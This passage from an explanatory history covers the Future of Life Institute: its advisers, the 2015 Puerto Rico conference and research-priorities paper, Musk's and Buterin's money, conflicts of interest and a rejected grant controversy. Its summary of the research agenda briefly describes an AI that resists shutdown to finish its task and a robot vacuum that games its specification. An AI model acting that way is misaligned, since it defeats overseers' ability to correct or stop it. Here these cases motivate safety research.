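Russell has the strongest record of actual work for the institute, and that work drew on his own field. In 2014 he helped a group of volunteers turn research ideas from around the world into a list of priorities for the Puerto Rico conference, where participants discussed and revised it. Tegmark told Wiblin and Harris that the institute had also worked with Russell on its 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. In 2021 Russell and Aguirre published an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

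Most of the other known contributions were public appearances rather than advice. Alda, Church and Wilczek took part in the launch, and Hawking and Wilczek signed the article. Such help could be valuable to an unknown organisation.

Attendance at the institute's second AI conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, gives a rough idea of which advisers were active. Tegmark's caption to the group photograph, which also lists late arrivals, names six of the 15 members of the Scientific Advisory Board: Bostrom, Brynjolfsson, Musk, Rees, Rossi and Russell. They include both of the board's AI researchers but only one of its six physicists and astronomers, Rees. Someone may have attended but missed the photograph, Hawking's disability made travel difficult, and an AI conference would naturally attract AI researchers. Even so, most of the board's scientists seem to have missed the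 institute's main event on its main subject.

### From "Scientific Advisory Board" to "external advisors"

The institute originally called the group its Scientific Advisory Board. The name did not fit very well, because it implied that the members met as a body and were all scientists, when two were actors and one was an entrepreneur. By 2024 the institute was calling them "external advisors".

The name probably changed in 2023. Wikipedia was still using the old name in March 2022, but a May 2023 version of its introduction refers only to "advisors", no longer to a "board of advisors". This is weak evidence, since Wikipedia's editors choose their own words. The picture of Hawking on the 2024 page is better evidence. Its file is dated June 2023, whereas nearly all the other advisers' pictures date from 2020, so the staff were probably revising the list that month. The new name also appears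 in a version of the Future of Life Institute's "About us" page that puts the staff at just over 20, the same figure as in an older version with the old name. This suggests that the institute renamed the group before its staff grew much larger.

A disclaimer accompanying the new list stated that the advisers had "no formal role in FLI's decision-making". This had probably been true all along, because the five founders made up the governing board. More surprisingly, the disclaimer added that "their inclusion in no way serves as endorsement of views they may hold". This distanced the institute from the advisers' opinions without establishing whether the advisers shared the institute's, so it left open whether Wilczek or Perlmutter, for example, supported any particular campaign.

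The institute had reasons to be careful by then. In March 2023 it had published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which had set off a worldwide argument. Its best-known living adviser, Musk, had voiced strong opinions on many subjects besides AI. Either fact could explain the wording, but so could a routine edit to the website.

Alongside the disclaimer, the institute said that it had consulted scientific experts and communicators since 2014 and was naming only "some notable ones". They could have done this without a formal role, because people can give useful advice without deciding anything. Including past advisers explains how Hawking could still be on the list, but it also means the list does not show who was advising the institute in 2024.

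By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had removed all the advisers from the page. A copy of its "About us" page indexed in June 2026 still refers to a "Scientific Advisory Board", but the text is probably several years older, since its history of the institute ends with a 2021 grant programme. Alda's profile was also still online in 2026, but it does not call him an adviser. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's profile of Nick Bostrom still described him as director of the Oxford institute, which had closed 20 months earlier.

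As of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute names only its directors and staff. The five founders still make up the whole governing board, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. The staff page lists 40 people, including Aguirre, and 23 of them work on policy. The institute now employs a liaison to religious communities in the United States, someone to build coalitions with organised labour, and a representative to the United Nations, all jobs that a well-connected adviser might once have done as a favour.

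## What came of the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's ten million dollars?

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference seven months after its launch at MIT. Within two weeks of the conference it had an open letter from leading AI researchers and a promise of $10 million from Elon Musk, and by July it had chosen 37 research teams to fund. The institute and a second funder published detailed accounts, which make the advisers' work unusually easy to distinguish from that of the founders and volunteers.

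### Three days in San Juan

Seventy-nine people attended the conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The organisers wanted people who were building AI to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. At least eight guests worked for Google, among them the three founders of DeepMind and Google's general counsel. Other guests included Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society; Francesca Rossi, then head of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence; and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others that December. People who had been warning about AI for years also attended, including Bostrom and several Oxford colleagues, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh from Cambridge, and Yudkowsky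 and Soares from MIRI.

*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), published by the Future of Life Institute, gives a programme that started with AI's effects on the economy. The next morning's session was about how and when someone might create human-level AI. The most contentious subject, an "intelligence explosion" of machines that keep improving themselves, came that afternoon, in a session whose title included the question of whether this was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg. By then the AI researchers had spent a day and a half with the people making these arguments, including long breaks for small groups on the beach.

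The organisers kept reporters out so that people would speak candidly, and they promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* notes that they did not make the conference public until it was over. AI researchers worried about their reputations might otherwise have stayed away, because press coverage of the Cambridge centre had used pictures from *Terminator*.

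The ecologist Salvador Pueyo sees "technocracy" in efforts to keep the public out of discussions of AI risk, and complains that researchers treat a hostile superintelligence as a technical failure and ignore the economic system that would produce it. The first complaint applies quite well to a private meeting of professors and Google executives, although the organisers published the slides and the list of participants afterwards. The second applies less well, since the programme gave whole sessions to economics and law. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote a few weeks later in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the public needed to be represented in discussions and decisions about AI, though the conference had not done this.

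The founders did most of the work for the Puerto Rico conference. Tegmark phoned many of the guests himself, and he and three of the other founders organised the event locally with three helpers. Tallinn paid for the whole conference. The institute spent about 5 per cent of its $2.9 million budget for 2015, or roughly $145,000, on conferences, most of it on this one.

Two advisers, Russell and Erik Brynjolfsson, sat on the 11-member scientific organising committee. It also included DeepMind's founders; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; and Rossi, who appears on later lists of advisers. Such a committee could reassure AI researchers that they would be among colleagues. The group photograph shows five of the 15 people on the institute's 2024 list of advisers (Bostrom, Brynjolfsson, Musk, Rossi and Russell), but none of the list's six physicists and astronomers.

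### A letter that most AI researchers could sign

The institute published its open letter within days. The letter argued that AI research had become so successful that researchers should also study how to make AI "robust and beneficial", and that they could start at once. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the signatories, along with DeepMind's founders. By the end of the year the letter had more than 8,600 signatures, including those of the institute's founders and many of its advisers.

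The letter came with a list of research topics, which AAAI's magazine later published as a paper. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divides the topics into short-term and long-term priorities. Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute.

The short-term part begins with economic questions, such as which jobs machines will take over and what governments could do for the people who lose them. It then covers legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work. The rest is computer science, under four headings that the long-term part also uses.

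| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification ("Did I build the system right?") | Prove that a driverless car's software meets its specification | Prove that a system will stay safe as it rewrites itself |
| Validity ("Did I build the right system?") | Write a specification that captures what people want | Build a system that learns human values |
| Security | Protect AI systems from hackers | Contain an AI that might itself be dangerous |
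| Control ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?") | Let a person take over from an automated vehicle | Build a system that will not resist a shutdown |

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the difference between verification and validity. If its programmers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. The program meets its specification, but the programmers should have specified a clean floor. For much more capable systems, it may be impractical to write down everything people want. One alternative in the paper is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences by observing what they do.

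The long-term problem of control arises because a system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to prevent anything that would stop it from finishing, including a shutdown. The paper calls systems without this tendency "corrigible", a term it takes from Soares and his co-authors. It also cites MIRI's work on a difficulty with verification. Because of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, a machine that relies on formal proofs cannot, in any obvious way, prove that an equally powerful successor reasons reliably. MIRI had worked on such problems largely outside academic computer science, but this paper, with Russell as first author, presented them in AAAI's magazine. Price had hoped that the Cambridge centre would use its standing in much this way.

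"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" committed its supporters to very little. It presented its topics as examples of worthwhile research and did not predict a catastrophe. On human-level AI, it said only that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of success was negligible. It noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. On the intelligence explosion, it quoted an AAAI panel that was sceptical overall but wanted more research. The line about superintelligences that "would threaten humanity" came from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the paper quoted. The paper also rejected the label "anti-AI", which some people had applied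 to its agenda.

A researcher could therefore sign because of driverless cars, hacking or unemployment, without worrying about extinction. This breadth helps to explain why so many mainstream researchers signed, but it also makes the number of signatures a poor guide to how many of them thought AI might destroy humanity. Dietterich told Etopia News (2015) that promoting the responsible application of AI was already one of AAAI's purposes. The insurance comparison is also imperfect, because insurance pays out after a fire, whereas safety research is worth funding only if it makes the disaster less likely or less harmful. In 2015 nobody could be sure that it would.

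The institute was less cautious in its call for grant proposals, published later that month, than in the open letter, which needed signatories. It wrote that creating human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

Volunteers did much of the drafting. The paper credits János Kramár and Richard Mallah with "major input" to the first version. Mallah worked full-time at a software company, and Kramár had organised two MIRI workshops in Boston the year before, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet about the conference guests. Brynjolfsson, Rossi and many other guests commented. Russell, the only established AI researcher among the three authors, brought expertise and standing to the paper.

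According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the White House cited the institute's open letters in its reports on AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) understood that a programme director at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of computer science research, had contacted Russell partly because of one of the institute's letters. Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's in a call for research proposals. This is one of the best-documented cases of an adviser affecting another organisation's funding, and it depended on Russell's position in the field, since the programme director contacted him rather than the institute.

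### Musk's gift

Musk announced the donation on 15 January, ten days after the conference ended. According to Kumar, he was moved by the agreement among leading AI researchers. "I agree with them," Musk said, "so I'm today committing $10M". But he had told Tegmark the previous August that he might pay for a research programme, so the idea cannot have come from the letter. The letter may have persuaded him to go ahead, or given him a good public reason for something he already meant to do.

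The institute had hidden its conference from the press but welcomed reporters' interest in the gift. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) links to reports in *Wired*, *TechCrunch*, the *Christian Science Monitor* and elsewhere. CSER announced that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy.

As an adviser, Musk mainly contributed this money, but it came with conditions. Open Philanthropy, which worked closely with the institute on the grants, reports that the first round could use no more than $6 million of it and had to spend that at $2 million a year for three years. This caused trouble later, because some of the best proposals were for one or two years.

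### Choosing 37 projects from 300

The Future of Life Institute issued its call for grant proposals on 22 January, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary, a rough budget and a CV. Reviewers then invited the most promising to submit full proposals by 17 May, and the institute announced the results on 1 July.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required projects to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became far more powerful, and wanted to fund research that government agencies and companies would not. Anyone could apply, with or without academic credentials. But in *An International Request for Proposals*, which answered applicants' questions, the institute said it would reject researchers who merely relabelled their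 usual work to get the money.

About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, more than 17 times what Musk had made available for the round. The institute recruited 16 reviewers. It kept its outside reviewers' names secret, but said those in the first round were experts in AI, law and economics, most of them professors.

The only known member of the review panel is Dario Amodei, who had joined GiveWell's call with Tallinn four years earlier. He took part as a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, whose staff were starting their own inquiry into AI risk when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference. They paused the inquiry, sent two people to San Juan, and afterwards called the conference "a major update". Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought the ten would probably have failed without his support.

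By May, Open Philanthropy could see that $6 million would not cover all the strong proposals. It added $1,186,000, and Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates the award to August 2015. Howie Lempel, one of its staff, rearranged the budgets of about ten projects to fit Musk's three-year schedule. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, although the institute might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller.

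The institute has given the total at different times as $7 million, $7.1 million and $6.5 million. The awards listed in its 2015 annual report add up to $6.7 million. Sorting them roughly by title gives the split below, shown beside what the call had led applicants to expect.

| Type of work | Awards | Total | Share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% | About 50% |
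| Policy, law, ethics, economics and forecasting | 8 | $2.22 million | 33% | About 35% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% | About 15% |

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes the projects. Owain Evans at Oxford wanted to infer what people value from their behaviour, even though they procrastinate and plan badly. Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed an AI that would do what its human operator would have done, without needing to ask each time. Dietterich's team worked on systems that would recognise situations their designers had not foreseen, and then act cautiously or ask for help.

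Most of the policy money went to Bostrom in a single award of $1.5 million for a research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford said the award would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human machines. MIRI received almost $300,000 for two projects, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received $100,000. Musk's gift therefore paid for work at four of the older existential-risk groups as well as in university computer science departments.

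The next largest awards after Bostrom's went to Russell ($342,727) and Rossi ($275,000). All three appear on the institute's 2024 list of advisers, though Rossi may not yet have been one in 2015. Together they received nearly a third of the money. Russell and Rossi were obvious people to fund in such a small field, and Open Philanthropy, which attended the final meeting, was happy with the panel's decisions. But neither the call for proposals nor the answers to applicants' questions included a rule for applications from the institute's own advisers. Because the reviewers were anonymous, unsuccessful applicants could not check whether any reviewer had ties to the winners.

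At least 13 of the 37 lead researchers who won grants are in the San Juan conference photograph, and their projects received about half the money. The organisers may have invited the people most likely to have good ideas, or the conference may have prompted some of them to apply. The other 24 award-holders do not appear in the photograph, so the call also reached well beyond the conference.

Open Philanthropy was impressed overall but had some complaints. Before the second stage, the institute had given it an estimate of how many proposals were high-quality, but Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong ones than this implied. The institute also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, which made the long application less worthwhile for well-funded laboratories. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought these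 withdrawals might partly explain why there was rather little work on deep learning, the method behind GPT-4 and later powerful systems. It blamed some of the problems on a rushed schedule and considered an organisation run entirely by volunteers "somewhat risky", although using volunteers kept costs low.

### What the grantees did with the money

The Future of Life Institute told Open Philanthropy that by April 2017 its grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 33 academic papers in 2017 alone, some of which may be in the earlier total. That is a respectable number of papers for the money, since many of the projects were to last three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

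The number of papers does not show whether the research made AI safer or would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy tried to judge this after a year and a half. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme, and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Six projects on policy and strategy did not seem worth funding directly, and at least some would probably have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who were fairly likely to have done similar work regardless.

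These judgements were quick and not independent. Dewey, who made many of them, had helped the institute run the grant round before joining Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. Even so, Open Philanthropy wrote frankly that it had become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as AI safety and carried on as before, a practice the institute had expressly said it would not fund.

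The assessment does not count how many grantees stayed in AI safety. Christiano did, and later led a safety team at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. Jacob Steinhardt, whose grant was for a summer school, used money from the programme for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016. Katja Grace's small project, AI Impacts, had enough from its $49,310 grant and a smaller sum from Bostrom's institute to pay a part-time researcher until September 2016. But all three had attended the Puerto Rico conference and were interested in the subject before the programme gave them money and time. A large part of the programme's purpose had been to win over established professors, and it is harder to tell how many it did.

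Some of the advisers became more active after the Puerto Rico conference. Brynjolfsson led an open letter on the digital economy, and Russell helped launch one on autonomous weapons.

### The Asilomar principles

The institute brought its grantees together in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. They discussed their research for two days before a larger conference of 146 participants, almost twice as many as in Puerto Rico.

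This time the organisers wanted agreement on how people should develop and use AI, as well as on what to study. They collected recommendations from earlier reports, asked participants to comment on a draft list, and had small groups at the conference discuss and reword each item. They then polled the participants and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

The principles cover research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Some are close to the 2015 letter, such as the principle that research should aim to create beneficial intelligence. Others go further. One is that developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Another is that systems that can improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. A third is that people must plan for the risks of AI, especially "catastrophic or existential risks", with efforts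 in proportion to the expected harm. Two years earlier, the research-priorities paper had mentioned a threat to humanity only in a quotation.

The high threshold made each principle more credible as a shared view, but it also favoured vague wording. A company can endorse cooperation on safety without saying which of its own projects it would delay. The level of agreement also depended partly on whom the institute had invited.

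The advisers had less to do here than in 2015. Advisers who attended had no more say over the wording in the poll than the other participants, and no adviser had a role like the one Russell had in writing the research priorities. The founders and the institute's growing team of staff and volunteers ran the process, and the principles carried the institute's name.

The California legislature unanimously endorsed the principles on 30 August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's history. The endorsement was a resolution, which does not have the force of law.

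When the Future of Life Institute announced the first grants, it planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's money on the areas that proved most promising. It held a second grant round in 2018, on artificial general intelligence. Some of this work was more political. The institute's *2018 AI Grant Recipients* lists a programme on Chinese AI policy and on whether countries could verify agreements about AI, and a project on how a race to build powerful systems might lead developers to neglect safety.

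## Who paid, and who was in control?

In 2020, five years after Musk's gift, the Future of Life Institute was a small charity again. It took in $482,479 that year and spent slightly less, according to tax returns on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. In 2021 it received $670.5 million, nearly all of it from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who was neither a director nor an adviser.

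### Early donors got the seats

The table compares the three organisations whose money is easiest to trace. The Future of Life Institute set up the Lightcone Foundation, the charity in the last row.

| Organisation and period | Who governed | Main known source of money | Donor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, first years | Its own directors | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Co-founders |
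| Singularity Institute (later MIRI), about 2006–2015 | Its own directors | Peter Thiel's foundation, about $1.6 million | Adviser by 2011 |
| MIRI, 2020 | Its own directors | Open Philanthropy, $7.7 million | None |
| MIRI, 2021 | Its own directors | Anonymous donor, $15.6 million in cryptocurrency | Unknown |
| Cambridge centre, 2012–2015 | University of Cambridge | Jaan Tallinn, seed money | Co-founder |
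| Cambridge centre, from 2015 | University of Cambridge | Templeton World Charity Foundation, $2.7 million, then $1.6 million | None known |
| Future of Life Institute, 2014 | Its five founders | Tallinn, up to $100,000 a year promised | Director |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015–2020 | Its five founders | Elon Musk, $10 million | Adviser |
| Future of Life Institute, 2021 | Its five founders | Vitalik Buterin, about $666 million | None |
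| Future of Life Institute, 2023–2025 | Its five founders | Lightcone Foundation, $70.5 million | Shares directors with the institute |

A donor's position depended more on when they got involved than on how much they gave. Tallinn promised money before the Future of Life Institute existed and became one of its directors. Musk gave far more a year later but was only an adviser. At MIRI, the Atkinses were founders and Thiel was an adviser, while Open Philanthropy, which gave several times as much as Thiel, had no seat.

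Donors can also have influence without a seat. Directors know that a donor who gives every year can stop. Musk had no vote, but the schedule he attached to his money shaped the institute's first grants. At Cambridge the university holds the money, so paying for a grant did not let even a co-founder like Tallinn direct how the centre used it.

Other funders of the Future of Life Institute gave less. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the institute lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn is the fund's main funder, so part of his support reached the institute indirectly.

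### Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency

InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles American nonprofits, puts Buterin's gift at $665.8 million, citing a 2024 Politico report. That figure fits the tax return. Musk's foundation gave another $4 million in 2021, so about $700,000 of that year's contributions came from all other donors.

Charities record a gift at its market value on arrival, which for this one was $665.8 million, but the institute could never have spent that much. Most of the gift was in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose price was falling, and selling a large holding of such a currency pushes the price down further. The institute reported a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021, and its *Statements of Financial Position* show another $150.8 million lost on investments in 2022, a bad year for both shares and cryptocurrencies.

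Subtracting both losses leaves about $390 million, or nearly 60 per cent of the reported value. This is an estimate, because some of the 2022 loss was on paper and the institute had a little other income. It roughly matches the institute's expenses over the two years, $395 million, plus the $11.6 million it had left at the end of 2022.

Nearly all the institute's spending was in 2022, when it made grants of $372.7 million. About half of this went to two new charities of its own. It gave $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora, a website that compiles grant records. Another $25 million went to the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations, and Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation* page records the foundation receiving the same sum. Kindora's list accounts for only a small part of the remaining $185 million.

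Much of the institute's money had moved into an endowment, though a reader of the 2022 return could easily conclude that the institute had given nearly all of it away. According to Siviq, another website that publishes tax filings, Lightcone's board in 2022 consisted of Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, four of the institute's five directors. Lightcone counted only one of the four as independent. It received $112.6 million in shares and other traded securities, and ended the year with $147.7 million.

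Lightcone has since paid for most of the institute's work. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record gifts of investments worth $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024, and Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* page lists two grants to the institute of the same amounts. In 2025 Lightcone gave $45.2 million. The institute's *Financial Statements* for that year show that one donor provided 99 per cent of its revenue. That donor must be Lightcone, so the figure does not show dependence on a rich patron.

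### What the gift changed

The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, almost 100 times as much as in 2020. More than half went to other charities, and $5.8 million went to media and outreach.

The Future of Life Institute also funded other organisations in the field. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists $1.86 million for FAR AI, which does technical safety research, and $1.4 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The Foresight Institute, which had warned about nanotechnology in the 1980s, received $290,000. AI Impacts received $162,000, more than three times its 2015 grant from Musk's money. Four young researchers won fellowships named after Buterin.

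Kindora lists grants totalling more than $16 million from the institute and Lightcone to the Improve the News Foundation, a charity Tegmark founded to help readers compare news coverage. There may be good reasons for these grants, and American charities are allowed to fund organisations linked to their directors. But such grants need independent scrutiny more than most, and the same few people governed both the institute and its endowment.

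None of the institute's directors received a salary before 2021. In 2022 it paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827, while Tallinn and Krakovna remained unpaid. Tegmark and Aguirre were by then working full time for the institute, at about 39 hours a week, according to Lightcone's return. But the three paid founders, who had started as volunteers, now had a personal interest in the institute's finances.

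The institute hardly needed other donors any more. Excluding Lightcone's grants, it received $624,714 in contributions in 2023, about $87,000 in 2024 and about $37,000 in 2025. InfluenceWatch reports that one person gave $600,000 of the 2023 total. The institute had chosen not to raise much money, and the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page says Buterin's "unconditional contribution" helps guarantee its independence.

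That claim is well founded as far as donors go. Buterin cannot threaten to withhold money he has already given, and the institute says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The institute can also criticise any AI company without losing income, since it refuses donations from all of them, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. But donors can restrain a charity too. Open Philanthropy examined the institute's first grant round closely and published its complaints. A charity funded by its own endowment has less reason to invite such scrutiny.

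The independence may not last. Between 2023 and 2025, Lightcone gave the institute the equivalent of almost half of what Lightcone had held at the end of 2022, and it also made grants to others. Lightcone's investments have probably grown, but few endowments could support spending at the 2025 rate for long.

### How Musk-funded was it?

In 2023 journalists often described the institute as funded by Musk. That January, VICE World News opened a story by calling it a nonprofit that had received millions of dollars from Musk. Later in the story, it reported that Buterin had given $25 million, when he had actually given about 26 times as much. In March, when the institute published its letter calling for a pause in AI development, Reuters described the institute as primarily funded by the Musk Foundation, citing the EU's transparency register, where the institute declares its own funding.

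The label would have been fair a few years earlier. The institute received $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 to 2020. Musk had promised $10 million, which would be about three-quarters of that total if all of it had arrived by then. VICE reports that he gave another $4 million in 2021. His two gifts make up about 2 per cent of what the institute reported receiving between 2014 and 2022. Musk's share is still under 4 per cent if Buterin's gift is counted at the roughly $390 million left after the losses.

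Tegmark told VICE that Musk was only one of many supporters and played no role in grantmaking. But Musk was still listed as an adviser and was much more famous than Buterin. The institute had used his name to attract attention, so it could not reasonably expect reporters to ignore it.

The description mattered because Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and critics suspected that a pause would help him catch up with OpenAI. The accounts show that the institute did not need his money when it wrote the letter, but they cannot show what he wanted.

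### Donors who invested in AI companies

Thiel was the Singularity Institute's lead donor when he became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff call DeepMind the first company with the stated mission of building artificial general intelligence. Thiel was therefore funding both an organisation that warned about this technology and a company that was trying to build it. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind.

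In 2021 Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, for Anthropic, Dario Amodei's company. Anthropic is now one of the leading AI companies, so any shares Tallinn has kept must be worth far more than he paid.

A conflict of interest exists when someone has a private reason to decide a question one way and a duty to decide it on its merits. As a director of the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn helps to decide what it says about AI companies. He could profit if the institute were lenient towards Anthropic, or campaigned for rules that Anthropic could meet more cheaply than its rivals. This would be a conflict even if it never influenced his decisions, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has.

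Tallinn has defended his investments by arguing that an investor can talk to the people building the technology and press them to take safety seriously, which is difficult for a stranger. He has also argued that if a company is going to raise the money anyway, it is better that the money comes from someone who worries about the danger.

Critics answer that the money still helps build the technology the investor fears. The second argument is weakest for a company's first round, when other investors are hardest to find and a reputable early backer can attract more. The investor Tallinn displaced might have funded another AI company instead. Access matters only if it changes what a company does, and conversations with founders leave little public evidence. Tallinn has expressed some of these doubts himself, acknowledging that even a careful new laboratory adds a competitor to the race.

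There is some evidence that Tallinn was not using the institute to protect Anthropic. Its 2023 pause letter applied to every laboratory, including Anthropic, and he signed it even though a pause would probably have reduced the value of his shares.

The Future of Life Institute has changed how it describes Jaan Tallinn's position. An earlier version of its *Finances* page said that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". By November 2026 the page said that he "has donated to FLI in the past" and took part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. Both versions disclose his double role as donor and decision-maker, but neither mentions his investments. The institute's ban on company money does not cover people who own shares in those companies.

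Critics have made the same complaint about government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concerns Jason Matheny, who held senior posts in the Biden White House. Matheny and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the newspaper reports that the staff later pushed for policies Anthropic supported. This overlap shows why critics want to know who holds shares, but it does not prove that anyone acted for the company, since people worried about AI often agreed with Anthropic before it had any influence.

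### When companies took the advice

People from the risk organisations also advised AI companies, usually with no more formal power than Hawking or Freeman had at the Future of Life Institute.

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. This looked like a considerable achievement for people worried about AI, because it promised outside oversight of a company trying to build general intelligence. But Google never published the board's members or decisions. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a meeting of an AI safety council at SpaceX, attended by Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, after which Musk concluded that the council was worthless. Musk was already quarrelling with Google by then, and he soon helped to found a competitor. Even so, a board cannot reassure the public if outsiders can't see its work, even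 if that work is good.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in 2023 and to Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, in 2024. He accepted a salary of one dollar from each and took no shares in xAI. This removes the most obvious financial conflict, but a company can still benefit from the reputation of a well-known safety researcher without having to follow his advice.

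Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In 2024 an organisation linked to his centre sponsored a California bill that would have required developers to have their safety practices audited. Critics pointed out that Gray Swan might profit from the demand this would create, and Hendrycks gave up his shares. He said the criticism was mistaken but that he wanted to leave no doubt about his motives.

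His centre belongs to the same network of donors and directors. SCAI's profile of Tallinn lists him as a member of its board, and the Future of Life Institute gave it $22,000 in 2023. Tallinn's seat matters more than this small grant because it puts an Anthropic investor on the board of a charity whose director was advising one of Anthropic's competitors.

### Who answered for the Nya Dagbladet letter?

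In August 2022 Tegmark signed a letter promising $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish far-right website, were setting up. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist magazine, found the letter in public records and published the story on 13 January 2023. It reported that the website had printed Holocaust denial and that one of its editors had urged readers to vote for a violent neo-Nazi group. Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, wrote for the site.

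The Future of Life Institute never paid the grant. According to its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), the application passed the fourth of seven steps, in which the institute told the applicant that it intended to make a grant. The application failed the fifth step, a further check on the applicant, in November, a month before Expo asked about it. The institute said that it had at first taken *Nya Dagbladet* for a right-of-centre newspaper critical of the establishment. It also said that Shapiro was unpaid and would have received nothing from the grant.

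The institute's first answers were less informative. Tegmark told Expo in December, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." When Expo showed him the letter, he stopped replying. The institute later gave his mother's death, on the day the questions arrived, as one reason for the delay. Expo then wrote to the board and the grants team. Aguirre confirmed that the institute had paid nothing and asked Expo to "direct any further questions to Max". A law firm sent the next reply, saying that the institute and its board had made the decision before Expo got in touch.

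Some effective altruists found the full explanation convincing when it came and thought the harshest critics owed the institute an apology, but others disagreed. One commenter on *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy* suspected that the fifth step normally dealt with formalities, such as checking an applicant's identity, and doubted that the institute often withdrew offers so late.

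It was therefore the governing board that had to answer for what had gone wrong, as the law would suggest, but the board was not well placed to judge it. Its president had signed the letter, its treasurer was married to him, and all five directors had founded the institute together. No members or parent body could hold them to account, whereas Oxford could do so with Bostrom's institute.

The advisers had no part in the decision, but news reports still named some of them. Expo mentioned Musk and Morgan Freeman, and VICE also mentioned Alan Alda. VICE asked Musk for comment and got no reply. The institute promised closer checks on little-known applicants and, in some cases, outside review of its grants, but it did not suggest that its advisers might do the reviewing.

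## Did these organisations decide what the field worked on?

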